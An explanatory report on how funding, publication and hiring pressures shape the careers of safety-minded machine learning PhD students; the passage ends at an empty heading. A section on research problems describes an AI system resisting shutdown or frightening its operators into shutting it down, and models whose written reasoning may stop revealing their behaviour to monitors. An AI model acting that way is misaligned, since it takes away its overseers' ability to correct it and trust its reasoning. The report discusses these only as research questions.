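# Career incentives for safety-minded machine learning PhD students and early-career academics

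## How a machine learning research career is built

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs that learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Nearly all current AI systems come from it. AI safety is the study of how to keep these systems from causing serious harm, including harm that could follow if people lost control of them. Researchers in both fields mostly train in PhD programmes in computing departments, and many then compete for the same jobs. Career incentives are the pressures this competition creates. To continue doing research, a student needs papers, reference letters, funding and eventually a job offer, and work on some research questions brings these sooner than work on others.

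### From admission to first job

A PhD in computing is an apprenticeship of several years with one professor, the advisor, who supervises the student, usually co-authors their papers and often pays them. In many US departments, individual professors also decide who gets in. According to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025), professors take an applicant when they have the money and the applicant's preparation and interests suit them. The University of Washington received 2,650 applications for autumn 2023 and made 179 offers. Professors there review the promising applications in groups, one for each research area. An applicant goes forward only if the whole group approves and at least one professor has interviewed the applicant and will argue for admission.

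Much the same happens in Europe. ELLIS, a network of machine learning researchers that runs a joint PhD programme across the continent, accepts fewer than 5% of the people who register to apply, and its selection centres on finding each applicant a primary advisor (ELLIS, 2025). Under ELLIS's *Guidelines for the PhD Admission Process*, the advisor makes the offer, which is sometimes conditional on funding. The programme lists "Safety" as one of 38 research areas. An applicant who wants to work on safety has to find a professor with a free place, a budget and at least some willingness to supervise it, so part of the choice of subject is made before the PhD begins.

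In the US, PhD students usually spend the first year or two combining courses with a first research project. They then take a qualifying exam, whose form differs widely between departments, and afterwards do research more or less full time. Some UK students commit to a project earlier. According to AI Decisions CDT's *Develop the skills to lead in AI innovation*, applicants to one doctoral centre for AI must say which research project they want, although they spend the first of their four years on taught units.

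New students seldom begin with their own ideas. In an essay that mostly gives Adam Gleave's views after doing a PhD himself, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan describe labs where junior students first work closely with a senior student or a postdoc. Gleave advises students to spend that time learning to run experiments and write them up, working on someone else's idea and, if necessary, on a non-safety topic. He suggests they switch to their own projects after a year or two, and later try to connect these into an agenda. The aim is to become a research lead, a researcher who originates and directs a line of work. Gleave estimates that this takes around five years.

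Many students spend a summer or two as interns at a company, where they may get more computing power than their university has and a future employer has time to assess them. Gleave recommends internships at safety non-profits or on companies' safety teams because most PhD programmes give students little practice in judging whether a result matters for safety.

A machine learning thesis is often a set of the student's papers with an introduction and some connecting text. The student defends it before a small committee of professors. Students also look for jobs during this final stage of the PhD, and their success depends on their papers, interviews, and letters from people who know their work, above all the advisor.

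Most new computing PhDs go to companies. CRA, the Computing Research Association, surveys North American departments every year. In 2025, US departments knew the employment status of 1,515 of their new PhDs, of whom 61.7% had gone to industry and 32.2% to academia. They did not know the status of another 578. In 2004, NCSES, the US government's statistical agency for science and engineering, counted 206 new computing PhDs out of 391 with academic jobs other than postdocs lined up. In 2024, it counted 378 out of 1,372. Universities are hiring more new computing PhDs than they did twenty years ago, but industry's hiring has grown much faster.

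Academia includes several kinds of post. A postdoc is a fixed-term research job under an established professor, typically lasting one to three years. It gives a new PhD time to publish more before applying for something permanent. A tenure-track professor teaches and runs a research group on probation. After about six years, the university either grants tenure, which makes the post permanent, or ends the appointment. According to the National Academies, only 13.8% of new computing PhDs with definite job plans in 2023 were going straight into a tenure-track post. Postdocs are becoming more common in computing. NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities* shows that the proportion of new PhDs committed to one rose by between 6 and 8 percentage points from 2023 to 2024.

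### How long it takes

People who finished a US computing PhD in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme, according to NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile*. The median from the start of any graduate study was 7.0 years, since many students take a master's degree first. Both figures exclude students who never finish. The National Academies report that 67% of University of California doctoral students in engineering and computer science who entered between 2009 and 2014 completed within eight years.

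UK doctorates are shorter, or at least funded for less time. UKRI, the country's main public research funder, usually pays for three to four years of full-time study.

PhD length varies more in continental Europe. The nominal length is often three or four years, and ELLIS requires its advisors to provide at least three years of funding, but computing PhDs tend to run over. DFG, Germany's main research funder, found that doctorates completed in 2018 within the research consortia it funds took an average of 51 months across all subjects but 60 months in computer science, electrical engineering and systems engineering. In a European University Association survey reported in Times Higher Education's *Third of PhD students in Europe ‘fail to complete in six years’*, 51% of institutions put the typical time at three to four years and more than a quarter at five or longer. That survey covered every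 discipline, so the German 60-month figure is probably the better guide for a machine learning student.

### Who pays the student, and who picks the topic

US computing PhD students rely mainly on one of three kinds of funding. The shares below come from NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients' primary source of financial support* and cover the 2,217 people who earned a computing doctorate in 2024 and reported their main source of support.

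| Main source of pay | Share of new computing PhDs | Who decides the topic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research assistantship (with traineeships and similar) | 57.7% | The advisor, within the terms of a grant |
| Teaching assistantship | 15.9% | The student and the advisor together |
| PhD fellowship (with scholarships and dissertation grants) | 14.9% | Mostly the student, if an advisor agrees |

The remainder used their own money (7.5%) or relied on an employer or some other source (4.0%).

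A research assistantship pays a student from a grant the advisor won, normally for work on the grant's subject. The advisor chose that subject when applying for the grant, perhaps before the student arrived, and how far the student can depart from it depends on what the funding agency expects. The pay lasts as long as the grant does, and a student who changes advisors will generally lose it.

Teaching assistants are paid to help run courses, so no research funder has a say in what they study. They still need an advisor who will supervise the topic, and teaching leaves them less time for research. The National Academies say that heavy teaching where research money is short is one reason students progress slowly and drop out.

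A PhD fellowship is money that a funder awards to a named student rather than to a professor. The National Academies call fellowships the most flexible kind of support, but few last a whole degree. Departmental fellowships typically run for one year, and those from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large US government research funder, run for three. A student who has a three-year fellowship and takes the median time to finish a PhD therefore needs other income for almost half of it. Fellowships are also scarce. The NSF's main graduate fellowship went to 207 people in computing in 2025; for scale, the departments in CRA's survey that year enrolled 3,140 new doctoral students.

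Among citizens and permanent residents, 20.0% had a fellowship or similar award as their main support, compared with 11.4% of students on temporary visas. NCSES found that 63.8% of the visa holders relied mainly on research assistantships and similar posts. Visa holders are the majority of new computing PhDs in the US, so the typical student in the field works on a topic at least partly set by someone else's grant.

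### Conference papers and the order of names

In machine learning the conference paper is the finished version of the work, whereas in most other sciences researchers present unfinished work at conferences and publish the finished version in a journal. Authors submit a paper by a fixed deadline, several other researchers review it, the authors reply to the reviews, and the organisers accept or reject it, usually within about four months of the deadline. Journals have no fixed timetable and may take a year or more, by which time other groups have often moved on to newer methods.

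The three most important conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR (the "top ML conferences"). Their deadlines fall at different times of year, so researchers can revise a rejected paper and resubmit it within months. Companies go to these conferences to recruit. The National Academies describe industry researchers using them to get to know doctoral students, and many large technology companies send large groups every year.

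Some programmes, such as ELLIS, state in writing that they expect students to publish in top-tier machine learning venues. Students on ELLIS's interdisciplinary track may publish elsewhere, but a committee has to approve the venue before the paper counts towards the programme's publication requirement.

The order of names on a paper usually indicates each person's role. The first author is usually the person who did most of the work. The last is usually the senior researcher, often the advisor, and the people in between helped to varying degrees. Two students who shared the work equally can mark themselves as joint first authors. Some theoretical areas list everyone alphabetically, so the order means nothing there. Anyone reading a student's CV will look for first-author papers, because a middle position leaves it unclear what the student can do alone. According to Gleave and colleagues,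 universities judge advisors partly by how their students fare, so advisors also want their students to produce "well-recognized first-author research" and get a good research job at the end.

### Three safety problems

A safety problem is a research question about preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control. Safety-adjacent topics are those that mainstream machine learning already rewards and that may also help safety. Examples include robustness (keeping a model reliable when its inputs are strange or hostile) and interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model). The line between the two categories is blurry because it depends on what the researcher is trying to find out. Safety problems also vary widely in what they require of a student.

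**The fine-tuning problem** is empirical and quick to study. Companies train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who can download a model can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own data. The problem is to find out whether fine-tuning weakens the refusals, even when the new data are harmless, and whether a developer can prevent this. A student can give a freely available model a few hundred dangerous requests, count the refusals, fine-tune the model for some hours on rented hardware, and then repeat the test. The student can have first results within days. A full paper, with several models, proper controls and an attempt at a defence, might take a few months.

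**The shutdown problem** is slow and conceptual. Suppose an AI system pursues some goal and its operators have a button that turns it off. For almost any goal the system does better by staying on, so it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. One natural repair is to reward the system for being off. Let *R* be what the system expects to score if it keeps running, and *S* the reward it gets if someone presses the button:

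- If *R* > *S*, the system has a reason to resist shutdown.
- If *S* > *R*, it has a reason to get itself shut down, for instance by frightening its operators.
- If *R* = *S*, it has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to keep the button working, or to make sure that any new system it builds has one.

Researchers do not yet know how to specify a goal so that a capable system accepts correction without any of these faults. Most of the difficulty is in finding the right definition, which has to come before any proofs. A student can spend a year on a promising definition, then find a counterexample in an afternoon and have little to publish.

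**The monitoring problem** requires access to a frontier model, one of the most capable models in existence. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check that text for signs of bad behaviour. The problem is to find out whether the text still reveals what the model is doing, and which stage of training makes it less revealing. To answer this for frontier models, a researcher needs their complete reasoning and the copies the developer saved at successive points in training. Frontier labs, the companies that build these models, generally keep both private. An outside student can pay to use the finished model, but will often see only a summary of its reasoning. The student can run the same experiment on a smaller open model, but the result may not hold for frontier models.

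### When usefulness and career advancement diverge

Gleave and colleagues write that academic incentives are "mostly unrelated to real-world impact". If the two are unrelated rather than opposed, some useful safety work will also earn papers and jobs, and a student who picks it gives up nothing. Gleave adds that a student with a hands-off advisor has three to five years of funding to work on almost anything. However, he is arguing from experience and in favour of doing a PhD, and a student on a research assistantship with a closely specified grant would probably report less freedom. For a student motivated by safety, the important question is how often, and on which problems, the work they think most useful differs from the work that earns the next post.

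## What conference papers are worth in the job market

Employers can treat papers as a threshold, so that an applicant needs a certain number to get an interview and gains little from any more, or as a score, so that each further paper improves the applicant's chances. The difference matters a lot to a student who wants to work on something slow, like the shutdown problem. If papers are a threshold, the student can publish enough in the first few years and then spend the rest of the PhD on the slow problem with little harm to their job prospects. But if every paper counts, each year without one weakens those prospects, however good the student's record already is.

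### The effect of one accepted paper

The best evidence on what a paper does for a career comes from *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026). It matched people who had published at 89 computer science conferences with their online professional profiles, which gave the education and job histories of about 150,000 researchers. The paper counts six technology companies as "top firms": Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft. Of the people who finished a PhD in 2005, about 5% worked at a top firm three years later and 26% were on the tenure track. For those who finished in 2020, the figures were 11% and 15%.

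Each additional AI conference paper a PhD student publishes before graduating is associated with a 0.7 percentage point higher chance that their first job is at one of the six top firms, an increase of about 9% over the average chance. Papers in other areas of computing are associated with academic jobs instead, and PhDs with AI papers are slightly less likely than others to start on the tenure track. These correlations may reflect students' goals more than employers' preferences, since a student who already wants to work at Google may write AI papers for that reason.

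The economists used ICLR to isolate the effect of the paper itself. Since 2017, the conference has made every submission public, accepted or not, along with its reviews and the final decision. Three or four reviewers rate each paper from 1 to 10, and a 6 means "marginally accept". ICLR accepts more than 80% of papers that average above 6.5 and rejects most that average below 5. For papers in between, the decision depends heavily on which editor handles them. The economists can therefore estimate what acceptance is worth by comparing the later careers of students whose papers got similar reviews but different decisions.

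Miserocchi and colleagues describe their sample as about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. Their main estimates use 50,994 yearly records, nine per person, so they cover about 5,700 people. None of them worked at a top firm in the year before the conference, and just over half were students or postdocs.

ICLR mostly accepts better papers, so a simple comparison of accepted and rejected authors would mislead. The most common score on a paper averaged 6.3 for accepted authors and 4.0 for rejected authors. The economists therefore estimated each author's probability of acceptance, *p*, from the paper's most common and lowest scores, the number of co-authors, and the author's age, gender, education, earlier publications and earlier jobs. They gave each rejected author a weight of *p* / (1 − *p*), so an author with a 10% chance of acceptance has a weight of about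 0.11, and one with an 80% chance has a weight of 4. With these weights, the two groups have the same averages on everything used to estimate *p*.

The last step, called difference-in-differences, compares how the two groups' employment changed:

effect of acceptance = (change among accepted authors) − (change among weighted rejected authors)

Among students and postdocs, the share working at a top firm rose by 11.7 percentage points for those whose papers were accepted and by 6.0 points for those whose papers were rejected, after adjustment for the calendar year. The estimated effect of acceptance is therefore 5.7 points.

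| Position in the year before the conference | Effect of acceptance on working at a top firm (percentage points) | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone outside the six firms | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| Students and postdocs | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| Other academics | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Employees of other companies | 4.2 | 2.9 |

The standard errors are large, so for students and postdocs the data are compatible with any effect between about 1 and 10 points. The effect grows from 1.8 points in the year of the conference to 9.4 points three years later, perhaps because many of the students still had to finish their degrees.

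These results depend mainly on the assumption that, without the ICLR decision, the careers of accepted and rejected authors with the same measured characteristics would have changed in parallel. This may not hold exactly. Even after weighting, accepted papers scored an average of 0.38 points higher than rejected ones, so part of the effect may come from better papers, which a recruiter could notice with or without ICLR's approval. The data also do not record how much each person wanted an industry job. On the other hand, the estimate is probably lowered by the fact that many rejected authors presumably got the same paper into another conference some months later. The study therefore partly measures the effect of publishing a paper sooner, and the effect of publishing it rather than never publishing it may be larger.

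Some of the benefit may come from attending the conference. Companies pay $5,000 to $100,000 to sponsor ICLR in exchange for a booth and a chance to recruit. Having a paper accepted raised the chance that a student or postdoc would join one of that year's smaller sponsors within a year by about 1 percentage point. It had no effect on joining companies that sponsored ICLR only in the year before or after, which suggests that meeting recruiters in person helps a little.

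Men and women benefited differently from having a paper accepted. Among the 2,354 male students and postdocs, acceptance raised the chance of working at a top firm three years later by 9.4 percentage points but did not improve the chance of a tenure-track job. The 728 women were about 7 percentage points more likely to be on the tenure track one to two years after an acceptance, but saw no lasting gain at top firms. Miserocchi and colleagues suggest that universities' efforts to hire more women could explain the difference in tenure-track outcomes. The sample of women is small, and the estimates of their chances at top firms vary a lot from year to year.

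*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census employment records and found that those who move to industry publish less but patent more. The study followed researchers who joined top firms for five years on either side of the move and compared them with people who took tenure-track posts. Before the move, the researchers bound for top firms had published more, especially in AI. Five years after it, their yearly output had fallen by about 57% relative to the new professors, and their output at AI conferences by about 46%. The AI papers they still published were more likely than before to be among the most cited. Some of the missing work probably continues in private. A student who plans to spend a few years at a company and then apply for professorships should expect fewer publications from those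 years.

These results may not apply well to a student finishing in 2026. The ICLR authors submitted by 2020 and the job histories stop in 2023, so most of the data come from before the boom in large language models. The list of top firms includes Google DeepMind, as part of Alphabet, but leaves out Anthropic and OpenAI, which are the obvious places to apply for many safety-minded students. An author who joined either one counts as not having moved to a top firm. The estimates cover all listed authors and papers on every subject, so they do not show what a first-author paper is worth, or whether a safety paper is worth as much as any other.

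### Getting an interview at a company

Companies seldom say how many papers they want. In July 2023 the chipmaker Nvidia advertised a research job that required at least eight papers at prominent conferences. The Hindu reported that after researchers complained, Nvidia apologised, called the requirement an "error" and said it did not want to sacrifice quality for quantity. A manager at Accenture Labs told the newspaper that a paper takes a researcher 10 to 12 months. At that pace, eight papers written one after another would take around seven or eight years, longer than most PhDs, so in practice Nvidia was asking for people who had co-authored a lot. The research scientist advertisements from Amazon and Google that Miserocchi and colleagues reproduce are vaguer, requiring a graduate degree and listing publications as a preferred qualification.

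More recently, Sapora (2026), in *ML Job Interviews*, describes looking for research scientist jobs after a machine learning PhD and getting offers from DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs, Cohere, Meta and a startup. Her rough benchmark for consistently getting interviews at top labs is three or more first-author papers plus at least one internship or industry job. She had four first-author or joint first-author papers at the top ML conferences, an internship at Apple and earlier experience as a software engineer at Meta.

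Sapora writes that more papers do not help once applicants are getting interviews. Interviewers often have not looked at their CV. Applicants go through three to eight technical interviews, in which they might solve programming puzzles, find bugs in training code or write part of a language model from scratch. Sapora knows "extremely impressive researchers" who failed because they had not prepared, and she recommends at least a month of regular study. For a student in the last year of a PhD, that month may help more than submitting another paper.

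This threshold is one person's estimate. Her own record was above it, so she could not see what happens to an applicant with two papers, or with five papers and no internship. Even with that record, Waymo, Wayve and SpaceXAI never interviewed her, and she heard nothing from Anthropic until a former colleague referred her.

Sapora also mentions "trendier topics", along with more papers and better internships, as a way to get more interviews. If she is right, recruiters consider the topics of papers as well as the number. A paper on the fine-tuning problem probably looks relevant to almost any recruiter in the field, because it involves the language models that companies sell. A paper defining shutdown behaviour may interest only a few teams, even if it appears at the same conference.

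### Getting invited to give a job talk

Departments hiring a new professor invite a few applicants to visit and present their research in a "job talk". *ICLR Points* (Luo, 2025) examines the publications of 57 PhD students and postdocs who gave job talks at top-30 computer science departments in 2024–2025. They averaged about 7.5 "ICLR points" of first-author work.

An ICLR point is the average effort behind one paper at a top ML conference. Luo needed a unit like this because researchers in some areas publish far more papers than researchers in others. As a stand-in for effort, he used the number of professors in each area, splitting those who work in several areas between them:

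points per paper in an area = (professors per paper in that area) / (professors per paper in machine learning)

From 2019 to 2023, machine learning had the equivalent of 1,717 full-time professors and 22,851 papers at its top conferences, or 0.075 professors per paper. Programming languages had 278 professors and 736 papers, or 0.378 professors per paper. If a machine learning paper is worth 1 point, a programming languages paper is therefore worth 5.03, a computer security paper 3.15, and a computer vision paper 0.83.

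The conversion assumes that professors in every area put in the same effort and that most of it goes into papers for top conferences. It counts professors but not their students, so an area where each professor has many students will look easier than it is. It works better for rough comparisons than for ranking individual people.

The candidates' scores varied a lot by area:

| Candidate's area | Mean first-author ICLR points | Median |
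| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 5.32 | 5.08 |
| Systems | 9.66 | 9.41 |
| Theory | 3.31 | 3.48 |
| Interdisciplinary areas | 3.87 | 3.59 |
| All 57 candidates | 7.45 | 5.54 |

A typical AI candidate had about five points, equivalent to five first-author papers at the top ML conferences. The overall average of 7.5 is too high a target for a machine learning student, because the systems candidates pull it up. If other papers count too, the median AI candidate had 11.7 points.

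Luo's sample includes only candidates who reached the job talk, so it can't show how much papers mattered in getting them there. If the AI applicants who were rejected earlier also averaged five points, departments must have chosen on something else, such as letters or research plans. If those applicants averaged two points, papers could have been the main factor. The 57 records are consistent with either possibility. Luo also does not report who got an offer, so the data can't show whether candidates with eight points did better than those with four. He warns against using the points as the only criterion in hiring, partly because researchers would then start choosing subjects for the points they earn.

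### Openings and pay

The faculty market got tighter in 2025. The departments surveyed for the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* tried to fill 388 posts for assistant professors, the usual starting rank on the tenure track, and filled 303. Among departments that answered the survey every year, the number of assistant professors fell 6.6% from 2024, although it was still 20% higher than in 2020. Departments expected to have about 11.5% more assistant professors a year later, but budgets sometimes prevent planned hiring.

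Few of these posts go to people straight out of a PhD. The Computing Research Association recorded the previous position of 218 new assistant professors. Of these, 38% had been postdocs, 34% came from other universities and 17% were new PhDs. Departments that reported degrees for the association's *Doctoral Programs* awarded 2,198 doctorates that year, about seven for every assistant professor post filled. The real odds are somewhat better, because the two sets of departments are not identical and universities without PhD programmes also hire professors.

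Universities nevertheless had trouble filling their posts. When departments explained why a search at any rank had failed, 46% said candidates had turned them down, and only 21% said they had found no one who met their goals. Departments seem to be competing with each other and with companies for the same few people. A strong candidate can have several offers while a slightly weaker one has none.

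These figures cover all of computing, and hiring in AI may be stronger than the average. Johns Hopkins University plans to hire more than 100 tenure-track professors for a new data science and AI institute, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025). One university's plan is weak evidence about the whole market, but 100 posts is a lot compared with the 303 assistant professor posts that departments across North America filled in 2025.

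The share of new computing PhDs who join companies has shown no clear trend in recent years. In the US departments that the Computing Research Association can track over time, it fell from 63% in 2022 to 55% in 2024, then regained most of that drop in 2025. The share may be higher in AI. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), a study of how companies have changed AI research, cites an older estimate of 70%.

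Newly hired assistant professors in the US had a median nine-month salary of $128,000 in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Salaries*. The middle 80% earned between about $106,000 and $152,000. At the same rate, the median for a full year would be about $171,000. New postdocs had a median salary of about $63,000.

Industry pays more than academia, and the gap is widest at the very top. Akcigit and colleagues found that the best-paid 1% of industry scientists who publish earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. They also report that, in 2015 dollars, top 1% earnings rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in industry, and from $301,000 to $392,000 in academia. Average academic salaries fell over the same period after inflation. These top earnings are not a likely offer for a new PhD, but they show why a company can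 usually outbid a university for the people both want most, and why a paper that helps someone get an industry job can be worth so much money.

### Threshold or score

For research jobs at companies, candidates probably need enough papers to pass a threshold, after which more papers add little. Sapora says so directly, and her account of the interviews explains why, since the later stages test skills that a longer publication list does not demonstrate. Miserocchi and colleagues' results are at least consistent with the first success mattering most. Having a first ICLR submission accepted raised a student's or postdoc's chance of working at a top firm by 5.7 percentage points, while each AI paper before a PhD was associated with an average increase of only 0.7 points.

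That comparison is only suggestive, because the 5.7 points are an estimated effect over several years, while the 0.7 points are a correlation with the first job after the degree. The second calculation also assumes that every paper adds the same amount, so it could not show whether the gains level off. Settling the question would require records of the applicants companies rejected as well as those they interviewed.

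Faculty hiring looks more like a competition in which more papers could keep helping. There are few posts, and departments compare applicants with one another. The AI candidates who reached the job talk had about five first-author papers, while Sapora's benchmark is three. But five may just be a higher threshold, above which departments choose based on letters and the talk.

Starting on a slow safety problem does the least harm to someone's chances of a company job if they already have three or so first-author papers and an internship. Someone who wants to be a professor has less room to slow down and may need to keep publishing while working on the problem. Starting at the beginning of the PhD does the most harm, because the student has no papers yet and the first one would make the most difference.

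## What AI safety teams hire for

Safety teams at frontier labs have different requirements from those for professorships or general research jobs. Most of the safety jobs below do not require papers, and several do not require a PhD. The labs mainly want people who can build and run experiments on large models. Hiring managers also give great weight to a recommendation from someone they trust who has worked with the applicant.

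### What the advertisements ask for

The jobs differ in content as well as requirements. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) involves running experiments on how models misbehave and how people can oversee them. Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning* is for people who want to train models to be more honest. At OpenAI, *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* involves teaching AI agents to avoid harmful actions, *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* involves building safeguards for the most capable models, and *Researcher, Misalignment Research* is a senior job demonstrating how AI could go badly wrong. At Google DeepMind, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* (2026) is on the team that works on extreme risks from future AI, and *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training* (2026)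 concerns the safety of the company's Gemini models.

| Post in 2026 | Degree | Papers | Engineering or research experience | Knowledge of safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, alignment (June) | Bachelor's or equivalent | An extra | "Significant" engineering, some research | Some familiarity |
| Anthropic, alignment finetuning (January) | Master's or PhD, or equivalent experience | An extra | Strong programming, model training | An extra |
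| OpenAI, agent safety (September) | None listed | None listed | Strong research or machine learning engineering, or similar | Not needed |
| OpenAI, risk mitigations (August) | PhD or other degree | None listed | 4+ years | 2+ years |
| OpenAI, misalignment (June, senior) | Helpful, not required | One way to show a research record | Ease with large codebases | 4+ years in safety or a related field |
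| Google DeepMind, AGI safety (August) | Bachelor's or equivalent | None listed | 3 years | Preferred |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini safety (June, senior) | PhD or equivalent | At least one | 6 years | 5 years preferred |

Anthropic's requirements did not change during the first half of the year. In January, it advertised the alignment job in London on the same terms and told applicants they did not need formal "education credentials".

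Google DeepMind is less consistent. Besides the senior Gemini job, which requires at least one paper, its *Research Scientist, Multimodal Alignment, Safety, and Fairness* job called for a PhD and a strong publication record at top conferences. A job with "safety" in its title may therefore still require papers. A job with a low degree requirement can also be hard to get. *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control* (2026), also at Google DeepMind, requires only a bachelor's degree or equivalent, but it also requires experience working where people develop frontier AI. Few students have that without an internship at a lab.

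Rohin Shah leads Google DeepMind's safety team for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) say they especially want mission alignment, agency and teamwork. By mission alignment they mean accepting that AGI might come soon, that it could threaten humanity's existence, and that the team has a responsibility to do something about it. Some of the team's jobs don't require an experienced researcher, but its researchers have to be fairly good engineers. Applicants can use AI coding agents in every engineering interview, and Farquhar and Shah expect most applicants who don't to fail. The screening interview has no programming puzzles, so the month of practice that helps with general industry interviews is probably less useful here.

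In February 2025, Google DeepMind told applicants for the same team's research scientist job that they didn't need a PhD if they could show comparable research skill. That is probably what most labs mean by "or equivalent experience". A PhD is one way to acquire and demonstrate that skill, but applicants without one need other evidence of it.

Nearly all of these jobs involve experimental work. Anthropic looks for people who prefer fast, collaborative projects to "extensive solo efforts", and a student who has spent two years working alone on the shutdown problem does not fit that description. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team is a partial exception. Farquhar and Shah write that the team bases much of its work on conceptual arguments about future AI, and in its 2025 job advertisement the team asked for the ability to reason about systems that do not exist yet.

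The monitoring problem has better prospects. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* job is on exactly this problem and offers access to frontier models, which outside students lack. ("CoT" means chain of thought, a model's written reasoning.) OpenAI doesn't list a degree or papers as requirements, but it wants hands-on experience with large models and depth in a related research area. A student could gain both by working with open models.

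### Why references matter so much

MATS, a training programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from labs, non-profits, think tanks and government in late 2025. They said that having worked with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, was much better evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications.

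MATS traces this to a shortage of supervisors. A senior researcher can guide only a few junior people well, so an organisation may have the money to hire someone but nobody to supervise them. It therefore becomes extremely selective and looks for people who can work independently almost from the start. A paper is weak evidence of independence because readers can't tell how much of the thinking came from the advisor. Someone who worked with the applicant every week for three months can judge that much better.

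The interviewees saw little value in ordinary academic references. One complaint was that "every professor says their students are brilliant". A letter is informative only if the reader knows how the writer describes an average student. Hiring managers in safety know this about other safety researchers but not about most professors. An advisor's letter matters a great deal for academic jobs, but it may therefore add little to a safety team application unless the advisor is known in the field.

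MATS has an interest in this conclusion, since its programme gives people the kind of reference that the interviewees value. It also chose which organisations to approach, and it describes the results as impressions rather than a quantitative study. Still, it reported some less convenient opinions, including the interviewees' view that three-month placements were often too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision.

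Teams most wanted researchers who could run experiments quickly within an existing line of work, which for now puts people who do slow conceptual research at a disadvantage. Most of the technical organisations expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the experimental work. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Shah predicted that demand would move towards software engineering and away from machine learning research, although conceptual ability and good judgement about what to study would still matter. A student starting a PhD in 2026 will graduate well after both forecasts have been tested, so neither is a good reason to choose a thesis topic.

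In *Survey results*, the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours reports what 38 leaders of organisations working on advanced AI look for in applicants. The leaders strongly recommended publishing work of any kind, including blog posts and software, so that employers can see what an applicant can do. They also recommended going to events and getting to know people. Several said that, except for technical research jobs, a short course or training programme gives enough background in safety to someone who is talented or has one to three years of relevant experience. The survey also covered policy and operations jobs, and its message that nobody needs a decade of experience applies less to a PhD student who wants to do research.

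The 80,000 Hours job board supports the impression that labs want researchers who are also engineers. Between March 2023 and March 2026 it listed 3,654 posts in AI safety and security, each tagged with the main skills required. At six large AI developers, including the three labs above, 111 of the 239 research posts (46%) also had the software engineering tag, compared with 23 of 196 (12%) at universities. The difference is large, although the tags are crude and the board misses jobs that organisations fill privately.

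### How MATS scores applicants

Labs seldom reveal how they score applicants. There is much more information about how MATS selects people. MATS is not an employer, but some of its mentors work at labs.

That information comes from 31 statistical analyses dated May 2026, probably published by MATS (2026), though this is unconfirmed. They have no named author, and MATS does not seem to link to them from its website. The author was almost certainly an insider, because the analyses use application forms, mentors' ratings and alumni survey answers, and include first-person recommendations for the next selection round. The conclusions may not be MATS's official view.

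About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short and scored the rest against written criteria. About 600 people could then apply to individual mentors, and about 120 received offers. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* gives the formula for applicants who wanted to do experimental research:

score = 0.50 × *m* × (research skills) + 0.35 × (technical skills) + 0.15 × (soft skills)

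Machine learning engineering makes up 50% of the technical score, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. The multiplier *m* depends on how closely the applicant's research experience matches the work of the mentors they applied to. It is 1.0 for direct experience, 0.85 for adjacent and 0.60 for distant.

Suppose MATS marks each skill out of 10 and an applicant gets 8 for research. That adds 4.0 points to the total if the experience is direct, 3.4 if it is adjacent and 2.4 if it is distant. An applicant with distant experience would need 4.6 more marks for technical skills to match an equally good researcher with direct experience. Most mainstream papers lose some value because the mentors all work on safety, but the discount depends on the mentor's subject. A mainstream paper on fine-tuning language models might lose nothing with a mentor who studies fine-tuning.

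MATS chose these weights by judgement. The analysis tested them on 480 applicants who had reached the final stage. Of these, 65 had been ranked by at least one mentor as someone they might take. Given one ranked and one unranked applicant at random, the formula scores the ranked one higher about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weights fitted to the mentors' choices reached 71%. The fitted weights gave even more weight to relevant research skills (57% of the total) and none to machine learning engineering. Changing the relevance discount made almost no difference. The discount is therefore a reasonable match for the mentors' preferences, but this does not show that people with directly relevant experience do better research.

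MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares applications with the ratings mentors later gave to 179 people across three earlier rounds. The applications included a coding test score and level of education. In the last two rounds, reviewers had also scored each applicant's publication record, research independence, technical ability and motivation. Together, the available measures explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three rounds. No single measure, including education, was a strong predictor in every round.

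The evidence on publication record is mixed. The overview calls it the most consistent signal and recommends keeping it. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that it was the best single predictor of publishing after the programme, in the two rounds where it was scored. This is as expected, since people who have published before tend to publish again, and it does not show that their work was more useful for safety.

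These comparisons include only people MATS admitted. Someone who got in with few papers presumably impressed the selectors in another way, which makes papers look less useful among those admitted than they would among all applicants. The ratings are also imprecise, since mentors who rated someone highly on one quality tended to rate them highly on the others.

References from safety organisations predicted admission to MATS better than any other type of reference. But they did little to help predict mentors' ratings once the analysis accounted for the rest of the application. The samples are small, so these references may still identify better researchers. For now, MATS's records are clearer evidence that selectors favour people with these references than that they are right to do so.

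### The credentials of people who get hired

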